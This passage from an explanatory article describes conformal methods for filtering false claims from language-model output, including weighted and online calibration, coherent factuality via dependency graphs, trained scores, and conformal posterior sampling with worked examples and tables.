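In the earlier example, the 18 biographies were split evenly between famous and obscure people, and the shared cut-off was 4 at an 80% target. Suppose 80% of users now ask about obscure people. Each biography of an obscure person gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each biography of a famous person gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The cut-off is the lowest threshold at which the accumulated weight reaches 80% of the total, which includes the new response's weight.

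For a new obscure person, the total weight is 18 + 1.6 = 19.6, and 80% of that is about 15.7. The biographies with thresholds of 4 or below have a combined weight of only 14.8, so the cut-off rises to 5.

This method requires accurate weights and a calibration set that includes every kind of prompt users will send. It also assumes that the model makes the same errors as before on any given prompt, which is no longer true if the developer switches from GPT-4 to another model. In principle, the weights could also reflect how likely each model is to write a given response, but two models rarely write the same biography, so the developer could learn little about the new responses from the old ones.

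Online calibration adjusts the filter as results come in. Hittesdorf and colleagues cite a version by Gibbs and Candès, called adaptive conformal inference. In its basic form, it changes the permitted error rate after each response:

α_next = α_now + γ(α − error),

where α is the long-run target, γ is the step size, and "error" is 1 if the response contained a false claim and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, an error lowers the permitted rate by 0.009 and a clean response raises it by 0.001. One error therefore cancels the effect of nine clean responses.

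If the permitted rate falls to zero or below, the filter deletes everything, which rules out further errors until the rate recovers. This limits the share of errors in the first T responses to

α + (α_start + γ) / (γT),

whatever the prompts are and however they change. Starting from a rate of 0.1, the limit after 1,000 responses is about 11.1%.

The method does not assume exchangeability, but someone has to check each response after the user has seen it, which few services could afford. A developer could instead check a random sample and update the filter only on that sample. The bound applies to the average error rate over the whole period, so the filter can make many errors just after a change and compensate later by deleting more text. A developer could adjust a hand-set threshold in the same way, since the update works with any filter that can be made stricter.

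### Steps that lose their support

Even with exchangeable data, any filter that judges claims separately can also remove a claim that later ones depend on, such as a step in a mathematical solution. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding p + q when the points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q) lie on one line. The ordinary conformal filter deletes a step that derives one expression for the slope, but keeps the next step, which sets "these" two slopes equal.

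Their stricter standard, coherent factuality, requires each step to follow from the steps before it, the problem and accepted background knowledge. To enforce it, a language model draws a dependency graph with an arrow from each step to the steps that rely on it. The filter then works as follows:

1. It removes the steps that score below the cut-off.
2. It removes any remaining step that relies, directly or indirectly, on a deleted one.
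3. It returns the surviving steps in logical order.

Calibration works as before, except that a threshold is safe only if the surviving steps are coherent as well as true.

Removing every dependent step can discard a lot of useful text, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues also adjust the scores. A step's new score is the average of its original score and the median score of all the steps that rely on it. The table applies this to their problem, with invented votes and a cut-off of 3.

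| Step | Relies on | Votes | Adjusted score | Separate filter | Graph filter, votes | Graph filter, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The slope is −3/2 | none | 4 | 4 | keep | keep | keep |
| 2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2) | none | 2 | 3 | delete | delete | keep |
| 3. So −3/2 = −9/(p − 2) | 1, 2 | 4 | 3.25 | keep | delete | keep |
| 4. So p = 8 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | keep | delete | delete |
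| 5. The slope is also (q + 5)/11 | none | 4 | 3 | keep | keep | keep |
| 6. So −3/2 = (q + 5)/11 | 1, 5 | 5 | 3.25 | keep | keep | keep |
| 7. So q = −16.5 (false) | 6 | 2 | 1.5 | delete | delete | delete |
| 8. So p + q = −8.5 (false) | 4, 7 | 1 | 1 | delete | delete | delete |

The separate filter keeps step 3 but deletes step 2. The graph filter avoids this by deleting steps 3 and 4, which leaves three steps. With adjusted scores, the votes for steps 3 and 4 count in favour of step 2, so step 2 survives along with step 3. The filter now deletes step 4, which is true, but no surviving step depends on it.

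Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems from Mohri and Hashimoto's study. To save labelling, they judged each step assuming the steps it relied on were correct, and used the graph to account for those dependencies. When they then checked the filtered solutions directly, the graph filter's success rate stayed within the theoretical bounds, while the ordinary filter fell short of its targets under the stricter standard. The graph filter kept about 80% of the steps at 90% coherent factuality, and nearly 90% at 85%.

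With adjusted scores, the filter kept at least 40% of the steps however strict the standard. Hittesdorf and colleagues found much heavier losses with the same kind of filter, which kept about a tenth of the steps at a 97% target on their own set of solutions. Mohri and Hashimoto's MATH sample had only 50 problems, so their results at the strictest levels depend on very few errors.

Coherent solutions can be incomplete. At a 90% target, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter. But the coherent solutions were a better starting point when Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill the gaps. Without a filtered solution to start from, 28% of the model's solutions contained errors.

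| Target used for filtering | Errors after completing coherent solutions | Errors after completing ordinary filtered solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 14.0% | 18.8% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 95% | 10.0% | 26.0% |

The completed solutions contain new, unfiltered text, so the conformal guarantee does not cover them.

The method also depends on a sensible graph. GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions. Its graphs for biographies were meaningless and contained loops, because facts such as a person's birthplace and profession do not follow from each other. Poor graphs do not invalidate the guarantee if annotators judge the coherence of the surviving text directly. If they rely on the graph instead, as in the labelling shortcut, a missing arrow can make an unsupported step look acceptable.

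### Training the scores and correcting errors early

Hittesdorf and colleagues kept the graph filter but trained its scores. A small change to a score usually doesn't affect which steps survive unless the score crosses the cut-off, so a training algorithm gets no indication of how to adjust it. During training, they therefore replaced each keep-or-delete decision with a number between 0 and 1, and lowered a step's number if any step it relied on was likely to be deleted. The finished system uses the ordinary cut-off again.

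The trained score combines 30 features, including resampling votes, a step's position and its connections in the graph. At the 97% target, it kept 1.76 steps per solution, compared with 0.73 for the untrained score. This 141% gain was the largest, but the filter still deleted three-quarters of the text, and the measured success rate was 96.55%, just below the target. At targets of 92% to 95%, the trained score met the target and kept 60% to 105% more steps than the untrained one. Gains were smaller on FELM, a collection of shorter problems from several fields, and the untrained score kept more steps at some targets.

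One solution shows why the extra features helped. All 12 of its steps were correct, but it used Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. The model rarely used this approach when resampled, so several key steps got no votes and the untrained filter deleted everything. The trained filter kept nine steps, largely because they were well connected to the rest of the argument. However, a wrong argument can also be well connected, and Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge that the trained score may not work as well on such arguments.

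Filtering cannot repair an argument, so in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) check each step as the model writes it. If a step appears to break a physical law or does not follow from the earlier ones, the system keeps the verified steps and generates a different continuation. It then applies a graph filter to the result. On PhyX, a set of physics problems, Mo and colleagues report 50.1% accuracy, against 45.8% for GPT-4.

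This is weak evidence for the method. The full system was built on a different model, Doubao, so the comparison with GPT-4 does not isolate the effect of the checks. The introduction also gives GPT-4's accuracy as 43.5%. In the component breakdown, a version without the dependency graph had higher accuracy than the full system (53.1%) and slightly more scientifically valid output (92.1% compared with 91.7%). Checking steps early may well help, but these results do not show that the graph adds anything on physics problems.

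### Choosing among whole answers

Emmenegger and colleagues avoid deleting claims altogether. Their method, conformal posterior sampling, generates several complete answers and releases one of them or an admission that the model does not know:

1. The model writes M answers to the prompt.
2. A second model rates each claim, assuming that the claims before it are true. The answer's score is the product of these ratings.
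3. The system rejects answers that score below a calibrated cut-off.
4. It picks at random from the remaining answers and a refusal. The refusal starts with a fixed weight β, and the M answers share the rest equally.

If m answers pass, the probability of a refusal is

β / (β + (1 − β)m/M).

With β = 0.1 and 20 answers, the system refuses 10% of the time if all 20 pass, 31% if five pass and 69% if only one does. If none pass, it always refuses.

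For calibration, annotators label all the sampled answers to each calibration prompt. At each possible cut-off, the developer computes the chance of releasing an answer with a false claim. If five of the 20 answers pass and one of them contains an error, this chance is 0.9 × (1/20) / 0.325, or about 14%. Raising the cut-off can make it worse by rejecting a correct answer and keeping the false one. The method therefore uses the highest risk at that cut-off or any stricter one, written R_i for prompt i, and chooses the lowest cut-off for which

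(R₁ + … + R_n + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The guarantee is again an average over exchangeable prompts, so this method protects no better against a change in users or models. It also needs far more labels than ordinary filtering, and the experiments used 20 answers per prompt.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared posterior sampling with their version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, using the biographies and MATH problems described earlier. Both methods met their targets on biographies. On MATH, posterior sampling lost fewer complete solutions than the filter at high targets, and the answers it did give were more likely to be complete at higher targets.

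Whether posterior sampling or ordinary filtering works better for biographies depends on how much refusals bother the user. GPT-5.4 rated the biographies that posterior sampling released as more complete and helpful than heavily filtered ones, but the ordinary filter scored higher when the ratings included refusals. The biographies that posterior sampling released were also slightly more likely to contain an error than the filtered ones that still had text. Posterior sampling can choose only among answers that the model writes, so if the model knows too little about someone to write an accurate biography, the only safe choice is to refuse.
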